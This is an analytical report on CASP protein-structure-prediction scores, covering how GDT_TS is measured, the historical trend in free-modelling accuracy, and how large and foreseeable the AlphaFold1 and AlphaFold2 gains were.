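# AlphaFold2 and the CASP accuracy trend: how sudden the 2020 jump was and whether it could have been foreseen

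## What does CASP measure, and how are its rounds compared?

AlphaFold2 is an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind, an AI company in London, entered it in the 2020 round of CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a blind contest held every two years since 1994. In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), judged that the problem was solved, at least for single proteins with a well-defined shape. How sudden that advance was, and whether anyone could have foreseen it, has to be judged from CASP scores going back to the 1990s, which are awkward to interpret.

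### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred, which biologists call residues once they are in the chain. Most chains fold by themselves into one particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The sequence is easy to read, but finding the shape takes an experiment using X-ray crystallography, cryo-electron microscopy (imaging frozen particles) or nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), any of which can occupy a laboratory for months or years.

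Computing the shape instead means choosing among a vast number of possibilities, because the chain can bend at every residue. If each residue of a 100-residue chain had only three possible positions, the chain would have 3^100 shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. A well-known 1968 paper concluded from such numbers that a protein must follow a specific pathway to its final shape. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call that argument fallacious, because the free energy falls progressively as the protein folds and guides it to that shape. Simulating the physics on a computer is harder. Even when modellers start from a nearly correct structure, local energy barriers trap the simulation before it reaches high accuracy, at least with practical amounts of computer time. The successful methods have therefore mostly relied on proteins whose structures or sequences were already known.

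That reliance is why the test has to be blind. Experimental laboratories give CASP the sequences of proteins whose structures they have solved but not released, or expect to solve soon. Research groups then have three weeks to return their models, and automatic servers have 72 hours. *Target highlights in CASP13* reports that 36 groups of experimentalists offered 75 proteins and complexes for the 2018 round, and that the organisers cancelled eight because the structure was not ready in time or relevant information came out early. Independent assessors compare the models with the experimental structures without knowing who submitted which (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). A few CASP14 targets had not yet been solved, and the crystallographer Randy Read reported on a mailing list that some laboratories could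 finish their structures only with the help of the predicted models (Read, 2020, *alpha-Fold 2*).

The assessors often cut a large protein into parts and score each part separately. The 52 proteins and complexes in CASP14 yielded 96 scoring units, and "target" usually means one of these units. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a newly solved structure picked at random would on average be easier to predict than most CASP targets.

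### The score

CASP's main measure of accuracy is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), which runs from 0 to 100. It uses one atom per residue, the alpha carbon in the backbone. A program lays the model over the experimental structure so that as many residues as possible fall within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true positions, and records the percentage that do. It repeats this for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and averages the four percentages:

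GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If a model of a 100-residue protein places 40 residues within 1 ångström of their experimental positions, 60 within 2, 80 within 4 and 95 within 8, its GDT_TS score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4 = 68.75. The other five residues add nothing, whether they are 9 ångströms out or 90. The more familiar measure, root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), keeps rising as such residues move further out. If 95 residues match exactly and a loose tail of five lies 30 ångströms away, the RMSD with the matching part superimposed is about 6.7 ångströms, which looks like a failed model, while the GDT_TS is 95.

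A stricter version, GDT_HA, uses cut-offs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If 20 residues in the example above lie within 0.5 ångström, the same model has a GDT_HA of 50. In *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models*, Li, Schaeffer and colleagues (2016) found that GDT_HA was generally 10 to 20 points lower than GDT_TS for the same models, so mistaking one score for the other can hide a whole round's progress or make it appear where there was none.

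Roughly, the numbers mean this:

| GDT_TS | What the model has right |
|---|---|
| 20–30 | Nothing; random models score here |
| 50 | The overall fold: how the chain runs through space |
| 70 | The fold, accurately; many atomic details from about 75 |
| 90 | Nearly everything, usually including the side chains |

These are rules of thumb. Among CASP14 models, a score of 90 corresponded to an RMSD of about 1.5 ångströms and a score of 80 to about 2.5. A model can also score high despite a local error where accuracy matters most. *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019) makes this point about the active sites of enzymes, where a drug designer may care about a dozen residues out of 300.

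Nobody expects a score of 100, because two experiments on the same protein do not agree perfectly either. Read puts the usual disagreement between careful repeat determinations at 0.4 to 0.8 ångström. The practical ceiling is less settled. The organisers treat about 90 as the limit, because the trend lines of earlier rounds level out there for the easiest targets, and they count anything above it as competitive with experiment. But that figure comes from models that groups built by copying very close relatives. Comparing experiments with each other gives a higher ceiling. Li and colleagues took proteins that crystallographers had solved in several crystal forms and found that the lowest score between any two forms was above 95 for every protein, and typically around 99. Their comparison leaves out segments that change shape drastically and uses the best-resolved crystal of each form, so it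 is close to a best case. Many CASP targets have lower-resolution data, and NMR structures are less precise still. Read preferred to describe a score above 90 as "nearly on par" with experiment, which seems about right.

### Templates, alignments and contacts

CASP sorts its targets by how much known structures can help predict them. Template-based modelling (TBM) targets have a detectable relative in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of solved structures, so a group can copy the relative's shape and adjust it. Free modelling (FM) targets have no detectable relative and have historically been by far the hardest category. A borderline class falls between the two. There are often few FM targets. *Automatic Prediction of Protein 3D Structures by Probabilistic Multi-template Homology Modeling* gives 26 for CASP9 and 15 for CASP10. With 15 targets, raising one protein's score from 30 to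 90 raises the average by four points.

A target without a solved relative may still have thousands of relatives whose sequences are known. A multiple sequence alignment (MSA) lines up these sequences so that each column holds the corresponding residue from every organism. The alignments that AlQuraishi describes often contain 100,000 to a million sequences, though many are near-duplicates. The organisers therefore measure an alignment's depth by dividing its effective number of sequences, which discounts near-duplicates, by the protein's length.

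Contact prediction uses these alignments. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often favours a compensating mutation in the other, so over evolutionary time their two columns vary together. Modellers use such pairs to infer which residues are in contact, usually defined as within 8 ångströms of each other. With enough correct contacts, a program can fold the chain to satisfy them. But if A touches B and B touches C, A and C will also seem linked even if they don't touch, and the early methods could not distinguish these indirect correlations from direct ones.

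AlphaFold1, DeepMind's entry at CASP13 in 2018, fed the alignment to a neural network that predicted the distance between each pair of residues, then adjusted the chain to fit those distances. AlphaFold2, DeepMind's entry at CASP14 in 2020, uses a network that directly outputs the three-dimensional coordinates and an estimated error for each residue.

### The trend line

To compare rounds, the organisers plot the GDT_TS of the best model submitted for each target against the target's difficulty, with easy targets on the left and hard ones on the right, and draw one trend line per round. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* (Croll, Sammito and colleagues, 2019) defines difficulty for template-based targets as a linear combination of how much of the target the best template covers and how similar the two sequences are. The left end of a line therefore shows how well groups did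 with a good template, and the right end shows how well they did without one. For most of CASP's history the lines started near 90 and fell steeply, so nearly all the room for progress was on the hard targets.

The measurements are also weakest at the right end of the line, where the targets are hardest. In CASP14, most FM targets had low-resolution X-ray, cryo-electron microscopy or NMR data, while 90% of the easiest targets had good crystal data, so experimental error may explain some of the remaining slope. Two NMR structures and one protein whose shape depends heavily on its neighbours were enough to lower the end of the line.

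Comparing one round's line with another's is also difficult because the targets are new every time, which Croll and colleagues point out adds noise and possibly bias. Assessors divide a protein into evaluation units partly by checking whether any group placed two segments correctly relative to each other. As groups improve, the units can grow larger and harder, which would mask some of the improvement. The difficulty scale corrects for part of this, and the organisers found that the average difficulty of FM targets on that scale differed very little over the three rounds up to CASP13. This is only partly reassuring, because the scale measures closeness to solved structures and leaves out alignment depth, and accuracy on FM targets rose clearly with depth in CASP12 and CASP13. Two rounds could therefore look equally hard on the scale and still differ in alignment depth, which mattered most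 to the methods of the day.

The databases available to predictors also grow between rounds. Croll and colleagues give a recent doubling time of about seven years for the Protein Data Bank and about seven months for genome databases. At that rate, genome databases would grow about elevenfold from one CASP to the next. A larger archive of structures turns would-be FM targets into TBM targets, and more sequences make deeper alignments. AlQuraishi thought this growth virtually guaranteed gains even without new methods, but contact prediction showed no significant improvement from 2000 to 2014 while sequence data accumulated. More data helped once somebody had a method that could use it. CASP scores reflect both the methods and the data available in a given summer, so rising scores don't measure better algorithms alone.

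One remedy is to run the same program in both rounds. The assessors in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* did this with ColabFold, a public server that runs AlphaFold2. Between CASP15 in 2022 and CASP16 in 2024 the top group's average GDT_HA rose from 71.6 to 77.4, which looks like progress until one sees that ColabFold's rose from 64.7 to 72.2. The assessors suspected easier targets. (ColabFold had also received fresh databases and updated network weights in the meantime, so even this yardstick was not quite fixed.)

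"Best model" can mean two things. The organisers' line uses the best model from any group for each target, so it describes a composite that no single group achieved. AlQuraishi plots one average for the top-ranked group and another for the runner-up. He ranks groups by the assessors' own formula, which at CASP10 did not pick the group with the highest mean GDT_TS. The two measures can differ widely. If one group scores 90 and 50 on two targets and another scores 50 and 90, each averages 70, but the composite averages 90. Blopig, a blog by protein researchers in Oxford, described the CASP14 line as the best team's predictions, although the organisers captioned it as the best models received. The error mattered little in that round, because other groups beat AlphaFold2 on only four targets. It would matter more in most rounds, and comparing one group's 2016 average with the 2020 composite overstates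 the jump.

Groups may submit up to five models per target, and a score may refer to the model the group ranked first or to the best one submitted. For 19 groups working on hard CASP11 targets, *Blind testing cross-linking/mass spectrometry* reports an average GDT_TS of 36.4 for the first model and 40.9 for the best of five. The type of average also matters, because a few failed targets lower a mean but barely change a median. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports a median above 90 and a mean slightly below it for the best CASP14 models.

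## How fast did free-modelling accuracy improve before AlphaFold2?

Free-modelling accuracy rose in two periods between 1994 and 2018. Groups learned to model some small proteins in the early rounds, then made little progress for about a decade. Scores rose again from CASP11 in 2014 to CASP13 in 2018, and the gain at CASP13 included AlphaFold1's results.

This record is hard to quantify because the available figures measure different things. The organisers draw a trend line for every round, but CASP's website states an average free-modelling score only for CASP12 and CASP13. Both averages use the best model that any group submitted for each target. For earlier rounds, there are only figures for single models, verbal judgements and a rough range. *How is AI impacting science?* (Nielsen, 2023) gives that range, putting the typical winner's score through the 2010s at 30 to 50. The last column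 of the table gives the precision of the best contact predictor, because contact prediction turned out to drive much of the later progress.

| Round | Free-modelling GDT_TS | What the figure is | Best contact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP1 (1994) | Near random, so roughly 20–30 | The organisers' later description, put on the GDT_TS scale | – |
| CASP4 (2000) | – | Probably the first reasonable model without a template | – |
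| CASP7 (2006) | 75 | One showcase model of one small protein | About 20% |
| 2010–2016 | 30–50 | Typical range for the winning group | See the next rows |
| CASP10 (2012) | – | – | About 21% |
| CASP11 (2014) | – | – | 27% |
| CASP12 (2016) | 52.9 | Mean over targets of the best model from any group | 47% |
| CASP13 (2018) | 65.7 | Mean over targets of the best model from any group | 70% |

The GDT_TS values in the table don't show a single trend because they measure different things. The 75 at CASP7 is one good result on one protein, and the 30 to 50 describes single groups. Only the last two rows, 52.9 and 65.7, are comparable, because both describe the composite of all groups. Even that comparison needs some care. Abriata and Dal Peraro, the free-modelling assessors for CASP13, warn in their slides, *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, that the exact definition of a free-modelling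 target may vary from year to year. Like the organisers, though, they judged the CASP12 and CASP13 targets to be about equally hard.

### Small proteins, then a plateau

*Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction—Round VII*, the organisers' account of the 2006 round, describes free modelling (prediction without a template) as improving from near-random results in the first round to "quite impressive models for some smaller proteins" twelve years later. The CASP website says the first ab initio model of reasonable accuracy (ab initio is an older name for free modelling) was probably built at CASP4 in 2000. Progress continued, but mainly on proteins of 120 residues or fewer.

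Most of those successes came from fragment assembly. A program cuts the sequence into short stretches, finds the shapes that similar stretches take in known structures, and searches for a way to join them into a compact, low-energy chain. The number of combinations grows very quickly with chain length, so a search that works for 80 residues may fail for 250. In the organisers' report on CASP12, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2018) credit fragment assembly with the correct folds that groups had predicted for proteins under 100 residues. Before 2016, groups had almost never predicted the correct fold of a longer protein.

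Much of the other early progress had little to do with free modelling. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, a review of the CASP record, finds that the gains from CASP3 to CASP5 came mainly on targets of intermediate difficulty. Better sequence-search tools were finding ever more distant relatives of those proteins, and relatives turned out to keep substantially the same fold even when their sequences no longer looked alike. Attempts to model the physics of folding produced some striking results on small targets but did not scale to large ones. The steep early rise of the trend lines therefore reflects progress in finding templates more than progress in predicting structures without them.

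Free-modelling accuracy then plateaued. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a structure-prediction researcher who competed at CASP13, first published his plot of the top two groups' free-modelling scores in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), a blog post written just after the meeting, which his 2019 letter drew on. His curve is basically flat for roughly ten years before CASP10, a period he describes as almost absolute stagnation. In *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, the organisers' report on CASP11, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2016) call free modelling "largely stuck for the last decade" but also report substantial progress on targets of fewer than 100 residues, using techniques that did not appear to carry over to larger ones.

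The two descriptions are compatible. If a third of the free-modelling targets are short and the best models of those gain six points, the category average rises by two points, and a couple of unusually hard targets can easily cancel that gain.

Moult and colleagues also tested whether the plateau was an artefact of the difficulty scale, using modelling servers whose code had stayed the same for years while their operators updated the databases. They compared the best CASP models with those of one such server, SAM-T08, from CASP8 to CASP11. If modelling methods had been improving, the gap should have widened, but it did not widen substantially. A second server with unchanged code gave a similar result, and so did replacing the best models with those of two leading expert groups, Baker's and Zhang's.

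The organisers then turned the test round. They ran the second server, FFAS03, on the CASP11 targets twice, once with current databases and once with those from six years earlier. Newer databases improved a substantial fraction of the models, in some cases by 60 GDT_TS points. So over this decade, databases were making many more proteins easy to model while the methods stood nearly still. That growth could not do the same for free-modelling scores, because it moves newly covered proteins out of the category. (Both tests used targets of every kind, so they bear on free modelling only indirectly.)

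### Contact prediction

Better information about which residues touch ended the plateau. CASP measures the accuracy of these contact predictions with a deliberately lenient statistic. For a protein of L residues, the assessors take the L/5 contacts in which a group has most confidence, counting only pairs at least 24 residues apart along the chain, and calculate the precision, which is the fraction that are real. They exclude nearby pairs because residues a few places apart usually lie close together whatever the fold. The headline figure is the best group's average precision over the free-modelling targets. For a protein of 150 residues, this means 30 predicted contacts, of which about 6 are correct at 20% precision, 8 at 27%, 14 at 47% and 21 at 70%.

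CASP has tested contact prediction since its early rounds, and for most of that time typically no more than about 20% of the contacts predicted by the best groups were correct. *A study and benchmark of DNcon* reports results on 13 hard targets from CASP10 in 2012. DNcon, one of the first deep neural networks for contact prediction, reached 20.7% (standard error about 3 points), while a random forest, a much older kind of machine learning, reached 19.3% (standard error nearly 6 points). Deep learning thus entered CASP six years before AlphaFold1, but at first it brought no measurable improvement.

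In their CASP11 report, Moult and colleagues attribute the long failure mainly to a basic theoretical error. Researchers had been scoring each pair of alignment columns on its own, for example by mutual information (how much knowing the residue in one column reduces uncertainty about the residue in the other). Such scores also pick up indirect correlations between residues that never touch. Statisticians separating direct from indirect causes and physicists studying systems of interacting particles had faced the same problem and had tools for it. Between about 2010 and 2013, several research groups adapted those tools to proteins. The new methods could discount indirect correlations by fitting all pairs of columns at once, but they needed at least several hundred suitable sequences.

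CASP11 in 2014 was the first round in which the change showed. *New encouraging developments in contact prediction*, the assessment of that category, reports that at least eight of the 29 participating groups used the new techniques and that the best, CONSIP2, reached 27%. This was a small rise from 21%, but the improvement was clearer on two free-modelling targets that had deep alignments. One group modelled one of them, T0806, with an accuracy unprecedented in CASP for a protein of its size. T0806 has 256 residues and less than 5% sequence identity to any known structure. No other group's models came close on either target.

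Two successes were too few to raise the average much, and Moult and colleagues found little progress in overall backbone accuracy that year. AlQuraishi says of his own curve that CASP11 "began to show life", but only barely, because most free-modelling targets had shallow alignments. However, among residues that the closest template does not cover, the share that the best models placed correctly rose from about 25% to 30%, roughly as much as it had from CASP5 to CASP10. Six targets accounted for most of that gain, and the success on two of them came from contact prediction. The organisers expected the fast growth of sequence databases to bring many more targets within range over the next few years.

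By CASP12 in 2016 most groups had adopted the new methods. The best precision rose to 47%, and 26 different methods beat the best one from two years earlier. Structural models also improved, and half of the 32 targets longer than 100 residues now had a model scoring above 50, the level at which the fold is usually right. On the target with the deepest alignment, of 5,095 sequences, the best group's most confident contact predictions were all correct. The best structural model of that protein scored 80, while 20 automatic servers averaged 39. The group that built this model had also used the predicted contacts to find templates that a sequence search missed. According to CASP's website, the backbone accuracy of template-based models improved more from 2014 to 2016 than in the previous ten years.

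Better methods may explain only part of the CASP12 gain. *Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12*, a paper by the developers of one of the strong servers, argues that easier targets considerably inflated everyone's improvement. Their server found very large and diverse alignments for at least six free-modelling targets, against one at CASP11, although the median depth hardly changed (42 against 44). Without those six targets, its precision was 35%. The developers attribute a gain of about 5% to their changes to the method, and much of the rest to the choice of targets and changes in the number of available sequences. MetaPSICOV2 was not the top performer, so its 35% does not simply replace the 47%, but a field-wide rise of 20 points from methods alone is probably too generous.

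At CASP13 the best precision reached 70%, this time because of deep learning. Groups treated the contact map as an image, a grid with a row and a column for each residue and a 1 wherever two residues touch, and trained networks on known structures to predict it from the alignment. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that several groups performed about equally well, and that the best predictions were entirely correct on ten of the 31 free-modelling targets. The new networks also depended much less on deep alignments. Groups had already tried such networks at CASP12, and AlQuraishi credits Jinbo Xu's group with the first serious version, in 2016. Theory therefore drove the first stage of the rise and neural networks the second, with some overlap.

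The 70% figure covers only the L/5 most confident predictions and ignores contacts that a method fails to propose, so it makes contact prediction look more complete than it was. *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13* (2019) also scores L contacts by their F-score, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true contacts found. By that measure, performance was about 24%.

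### AlphaFold1 at CASP13

The average score of the best free-modelling models rose from 52.9 to 65.7, a gain of 12.8 points. CASP's website describes this as an increase of more than 20%, which is relative to the starting score. The change looks more dramatic on the organisers' plot, where the CASP13 trend line runs almost level instead of falling steeply to the right, and stays above 60 for the hardest targets.

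DeepMind's models were the most accurate overall, but the 65.7 is based on models from the whole field. Abriata and Dal Peraro list six targets for which a group outside the top five submitted the only model they considered best. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also drew a trend line from the average of the six best groups on each target, and it rose similarly, though a little less sharply. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes an academic system that came third of 98 predictors by using deep networks to predict contact distances.

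Many groups predicted some hard targets accurately. T1001-D1 is a 139-residue free-modelling target with an extremely shallow alignment, only 0.04 effective sequences per residue. The assessors grouped nearly identical models into clusters, and their best cluster for this target had 106 models. The model they picked from it had an average error (RMSD) of 2.32 ångströms over the full length. Abriata and Dal Peraro count twelve hard targets on which many groups came close to atomic resolution.

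What distinguished AlphaFold1 was the kind of information it extracted from the alignment and the use it made of it. A contact prediction gives only the chance that two residues lie within 8 ångströms of each other. AlphaFold1's network predicted a probability for each of many distance ranges, so it could express that a pair was probably 14 ångströms apart and how sure it was. DeepMind turned these probabilities into an energy for each pair of residues, low at likely distances and high at unlikely ones:

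energy(d) = −ln [P(d) / P_ref(d)]

Here P(d) is the predicted probability of distance d, and P_ref(d) is a reference probability that corrects for distances common in any protein. Summing the energies of all pairs and a more conventional physics-based term gives a smooth energy landscape whose lowest point should be close to the true fold.

DeepMind had planned a more elaborate search for that lowest point. Two of its three systems at CASP13 assembled fragments, while the third moved the chain downhill by gradient descent. The DeepMind team (Senior, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) reports that gradient descent matched the techniques that needed more computation. According to AlQuraishi, the team discovered this halfway through the contest and essentially switched to the simple approach.

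Jinbo Xu's group had independently reached AlphaFold1's central idea of predicting distances instead of contacts. A few weeks before the CASP13 results came out, Xu published a preprint that did this with a network much like his CASP12 one. It did well on a subset of the CASP13 targets, and AlQuraishi recalls talk among some researchers that Xu would win. But Xu kept only the most likely distance for each pair and passed it to CNS, a standard program that builds structures from distance restraints, while AlphaFold1 used the entire distribution. Yang Zhang's group, which came second, still predicted contacts but fed them to I-TASSER, a sophisticated folding program that its members had developed over many years.

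No academic group had combined Xu's distances with Zhang's folding program, partly because groups kept their methods to themselves between rounds. AlQuraishi thought that such a combination would probably have come next, and that without AlphaFold1 its effect might not have appeared until CASP14. If he was right, DeepMind brought that effect forward by about one round.

### How unusual was the 2018 gain?

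AlQuraishi calculated the average gain per round in the leading free-modelling groups' mean GDT_TS between CASP10 and CASP12, and used it as the expected gain for CASP13. AlphaFold1 improved by about 1.8 times that amount, which he rounds to "two CASPs in one". Zhang's server, in second place, improved by almost exactly the expected amount, or about 56% of AlphaFold1's gain (1 / 1.8). The gap between first and second was still unusually large for CASP, and he called the result an anomalous leap.

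The estimate rests on only the last few rounds, and he asks readers to take it with "a mountainful of salt". The difficulty of free-modelling targets varies, so mean GDT_TS is an unreliable way to compare rounds, although difficulty had supposedly been stable recently. GDT_TS also rewards getting the overall shape right. On the stricter GDT_HA, the trend still looked good, but the scores were much further from a solution. He also suspected that the boost from DeepMind's entry might not come again, since a company with its engineering skill joins the field for the first time only once.

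The choice of baseline affects the answer even more than he suggests. Elsewhere in the same post he remarks that the gain from CASP11 to CASP12 was about as large, in absolute terms, as the one DeepMind had just achieved. That pins down how the expected gain was made up. Call the average gain per round g. The two rounds from CASP10 to CASP12 then add up to 2g. If the second of them contributed about 1.8g, the first contributed only about 0.2g, which fits his description of CASP11 as barely showing life. The 1.8 therefore comes from averaging one nearly flat round with one very good one. Other baselines give very different ratios:

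| Baseline | Average gain per round | AlphaFold1's gain relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| CASP11 to CASP12 only | 1.8g | 1.0 times |
| CASP10 to CASP12 (AlQuraishi's choice) | g | 1.8 times |
| CASP5 to CASP12, counting the flat decade as zero | 0.29g | 6.3 times |

These estimates are rough because they rely on rounded figures, but the spread is too wide for rounding to explain. The 2018 gain looks like a second normal step if a new trend began in 2016, but it is more than six times the usual pace if that pace is averaged over the flat decade.

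Several facts suggest that an acceleration was already under way. Best contact precision rose by 20 points at CASP12 and by 23 at CASP13, where DeepMind was one of several strong teams. Zhang's group made a full expected gain without predicting distances. The CASP13 assessors spoke of "2 consecutive huge transformations", and their published assessment, *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13*, presents the improvement as building on the one from CASP11 to CASP12. AlQuraishi says the earlier gain was arguably harder to achieve because it started from a lower score, yet it generated few if any headlines. He was certain that an academic group with DeepMind's result would not have received the same coverage. Press attention is therefore a poor guide to which round was more surprising.

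Looking back from CASP13, Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that the trend lines had shown very limited overall improvement in most recent rounds. By this measure, 2018 stands out far more than it does in AlQuraishi's plot. The difference arises largely because the trend lines cover every target, including many easy ones with little room for improvement, whereas his averages cover only free modelling. His measure is therefore a more direct way to judge how fast free modelling was improving, though it is noisier and does not correct for target difficulty.

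Differences between the target sets could bias the comparison in either direction. If MetaPSICOV2's developers are right that CASP12's targets favoured contact predictors, the 2016 scores were inflated. The gain from CASP11 to CASP12 would then have been smaller than it looked and the gain from CASP12 to CASP13 larger, which would make AlphaFold1 more exceptional. Croll and colleagues point out that target structures had grown substantially larger since CASP11, with more influence from neighbouring parts that predictors could not see, which would hide some of the progress in both rounds. AlQuraishi also noticed that even methods that had not changed since CASP12 did better at CASP13, which he attributed to the larger number of available sequences.

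On balance, the acceleration explains more of the CASP13 result than DeepMind's arrival does. New contact methods had been raising scores since 2014, other groups had the same central idea, and the second-placed group's result alone would have kept the field on its recent trend. DeepMind added 0.8 of the gain expected between CASP rounds, or a little over a year and a half of progress at the 2012–2016 rate. That was a large lead for a newcomer but a modest departure from the trend. The 2012–2016 rate rests on only two intervals, one of them nearly flat, so a forecaster in December 2018 could reasonably have fitted either a straight line or a steepening curve to the points.

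## How large was the jump at CASP14?

AlphaFold2 raised the average score on CASP's difficult targets by about 20 points in two years, compared with a gain of 12.8 points in the previous round. The best models from all the other groups combined improved by less than 5 points. About two-thirds of all targets received a model that the organisers considered competitive with experiment.

### The headline scores

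The best-known figure is AlphaFold2's median GDT_TS of 92.4 across 92 domains, which are parts of proteins that fold as units. It comes from *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind's account of its own entry. By the organisers' conversion, this score corresponds to an RMSD of a little under 1.5 ångströms, about the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

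That median mixes easy and hard targets. Other figures from the same contest describe different sets of models and targets:

| Score | What it is | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| 92.4 | Median GDT_TS of AlphaFold2's models | 92 domains of all kinds |
| 88.0 | Mean GDT_TS of the models AlphaFold2 ranked first | The same 92 domains |
| 84.6 | Mean GDT_TS of the models AlphaFold2 ranked first | 38 difficult targets |
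| 78 | Median GDT_HA of AlphaFold2's models | Targets of all kinds |
| 95 falling to 85 | Trend line of GDT_TS for the best model from any group | 96 targets, from easiest to hardest |

The figure of 84.6 is the most useful for measuring the jump, because difficult targets had the most room for improvement in earlier rounds. It comes from the assessors of that category, Kinch, Pei and colleagues (2021), whose *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* covered 23 free-modelling targets and 15 borderline ones. AlphaFold2's first-ranked model scored above 70 on 33 of these 38 targets, above 80 on 29 and above 90 on 14.

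Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that about 30% of the free-modelling targets had a model scoring above 90, and 75% had one scoring at least 80. Among targets of all kinds, about two-thirds had a model scoring above 90. Claims that AlphaFold2 matched experiment are therefore better supported for proteins with known relatives than for free modelling, although poorer experimental data on the hardest targets may explain part of the difference.

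AlphaFold2 also handled large proteins. At CASP13, the difficult targets with near-atomic models were all small, between 41 and 154 residues. At CASP14, Kinch and colleagues found no correlation between a target's length and AlphaFold2's score. Fifteen of their targets had more than 150 residues, and AlphaFold2 scored above 70 on 14 of them and above 80 on 12. For one of these, the 404-residue T1037, AlphaFold2's model covered 99.2% of the residues with an RMSD of 1.6 ångströms, although no known structure closely resembled the protein.

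### The lead over other groups

The assessors of the high-accuracy category, Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues (2021), report in *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* that AlphaFold2 produced the best model for 89 of 97 targets. At CASP13, AlphaFold1 had produced the best model in only about a third of cases. The number of targets on which AlphaFold2 lost depends on the criterion. The organisers count four using GDT_TS, while the high-accuracy assessors' figure implies eight, probably because their ranking also rewards other features of a model. Kinch and colleagues count two among their 38 difficult targets.

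CASP ranks groups by z-scores, the number of standard deviations by which a model beats the average model for the same target. Jumper and colleagues give AlphaFold2 a total of 244.0 and the next group 90.8, while *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* puts the runner-up at 92.1. Over 92 targets, AlphaFold2 averaged about 2.7 and the runner-up 1.0. Z-scores depend on how widely the other groups' scores were spread, so they show how far AlphaFold2 stood out from the field but not how accurate it was.

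On the 38 difficult targets, AlphaFold2 averaged a GDT_TS of 84.6, 18 points above the 66.5 average for the best first-ranked models from all other groups. The 66.5 average uses the strongest rival model for each target, so AlphaFold2's lead over any single group was larger. Pereira and colleagues found that AlphaFold2's median on free-modelling targets was about 80 on the stricter GDT_HA, while the two strongest rivals, both entries from Baker's group, had medians just over 40.

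Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann (2020) told the CASP14 meeting that AlphaFold2's lead grew with the difficulty of the target. The trend lines show a similar pattern when set against earlier rounds. The line rose by only about 5 points at the easy end, from roughly 90 to 95, but by up to 25 points at the hard end, from just above 60 to about 85. Individual targets varied a great deal, even among the difficult ones:

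| Target | AlphaFold2 | Leading rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1094-D2 | About 90 | 89.0 (FEIG-R2) | 1 |
| T1065s2 | 98.5 | 96.2 (Baker) | 2 |
| T1096-D2 | 78.8 | 70.8 (Zhang-Server) | 8 |
| T1049 | 93.1 | 71.3 (tFold-IDT) | 22 |
| T1100 | About 80 | About 55 (Baker) | 25 |
| T1064 | 87.0 | 42.9 (Xianmingpan) | 44 |

T1064 is ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19. AlphaFold2's model had an RMSD of 1.4 ångströms over 96.7% of the target. The runner-up got most of the overall arrangement roughly right but misplaced the strand at the start of the chain. Its GDT_TS of 42.9 is too low for the fold to count as correct, though well above the 20 to 30 of a random model. The next best group by placement of side chains (the atoms that branch off the backbone) had a GDT_TS of only 33, not far from random.

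Even on a target that CASP classed as easy, nearly every group could fail to produce a good model. *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14* lists how many submitted models scored above 70 on each of 13 single-domain targets. On five of these targets, four of them classed as easy, exactly five models did so, which is the most that one group may submit. In each case, a single group, presumably DeepMind, very probably produced all five models.

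On most difficult targets, however, other groups also found the right fold, and AlphaFold2 was better on the details. The other groups together had the correct fold for 81% of the 38 targets, and the better of Baker's entries had it for almost 80% on its own. On about 40% of the targets, another group's first-ranked model came within 15% of AlphaFold2's score. Kinch, Kryshtafovych and colleagues remarked in their CASP14 slides, *3D assessment*, that AlphaFold2's advantage on T1096-D2 seemed to be "all about the details".

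Side chains show this most clearly. Kinch and colleagues compared AlphaFold2 with the next best group on seven difficult targets with precise crystal structures. On a score like GDT_TS but for side-chain placement, AlphaFold2 averaged 62.6 and the next best groups 29.8. For T1046s1, the backbone scores were 97 and 81 respectively, but the side-chain scores were 61 and 30. A biologist who only needed a protein's general shape would therefore have seen a smaller jump than a drug designer who needed the positions of atoms in a binding site.

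### Were the targets easier?

Easier targets may have raised scores at CASP16 and could have done the same at CASP14. To check, Pereira and colleagues calculated target difficulty the same way for CASP12, CASP13 and CASP14, using how much of each target the best template covered and how confidently a search program matched the two. In CASP14, the GDT_HA of the best models stayed near 80 at every level of difficulty. When they removed AlphaFold2's models, the best scores fell towards those of CASP13.

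Easier targets should have helped every group, so the smaller gain by the other groups is good evidence that target difficulty doesn't explain most of the jump. Kinch and colleagues put the top models for difficult targets at 62 in CASP13, and those from groups other than DeepMind at 66.5 in CASP14. Easier targets might explain some of that 4.5-point gain, but they can't explain AlphaFold2's further 18 points unless they suited AlphaFold2 in particular.

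One way they might have suited it is through deeper alignments, which the difficulty scale ignores. But the organisers found that accuracy on CASP14's free-modelling targets did not fall as alignments became shallower, as it had in the two previous rounds. T1064 is an extreme case. DeepMind's first search found only 19 aligned sequences and a wider one only 24. (DeepMind's tests on a larger set of proteins did show some loss of accuracy below about 30 sequences, so the dependence had not disappeared.)

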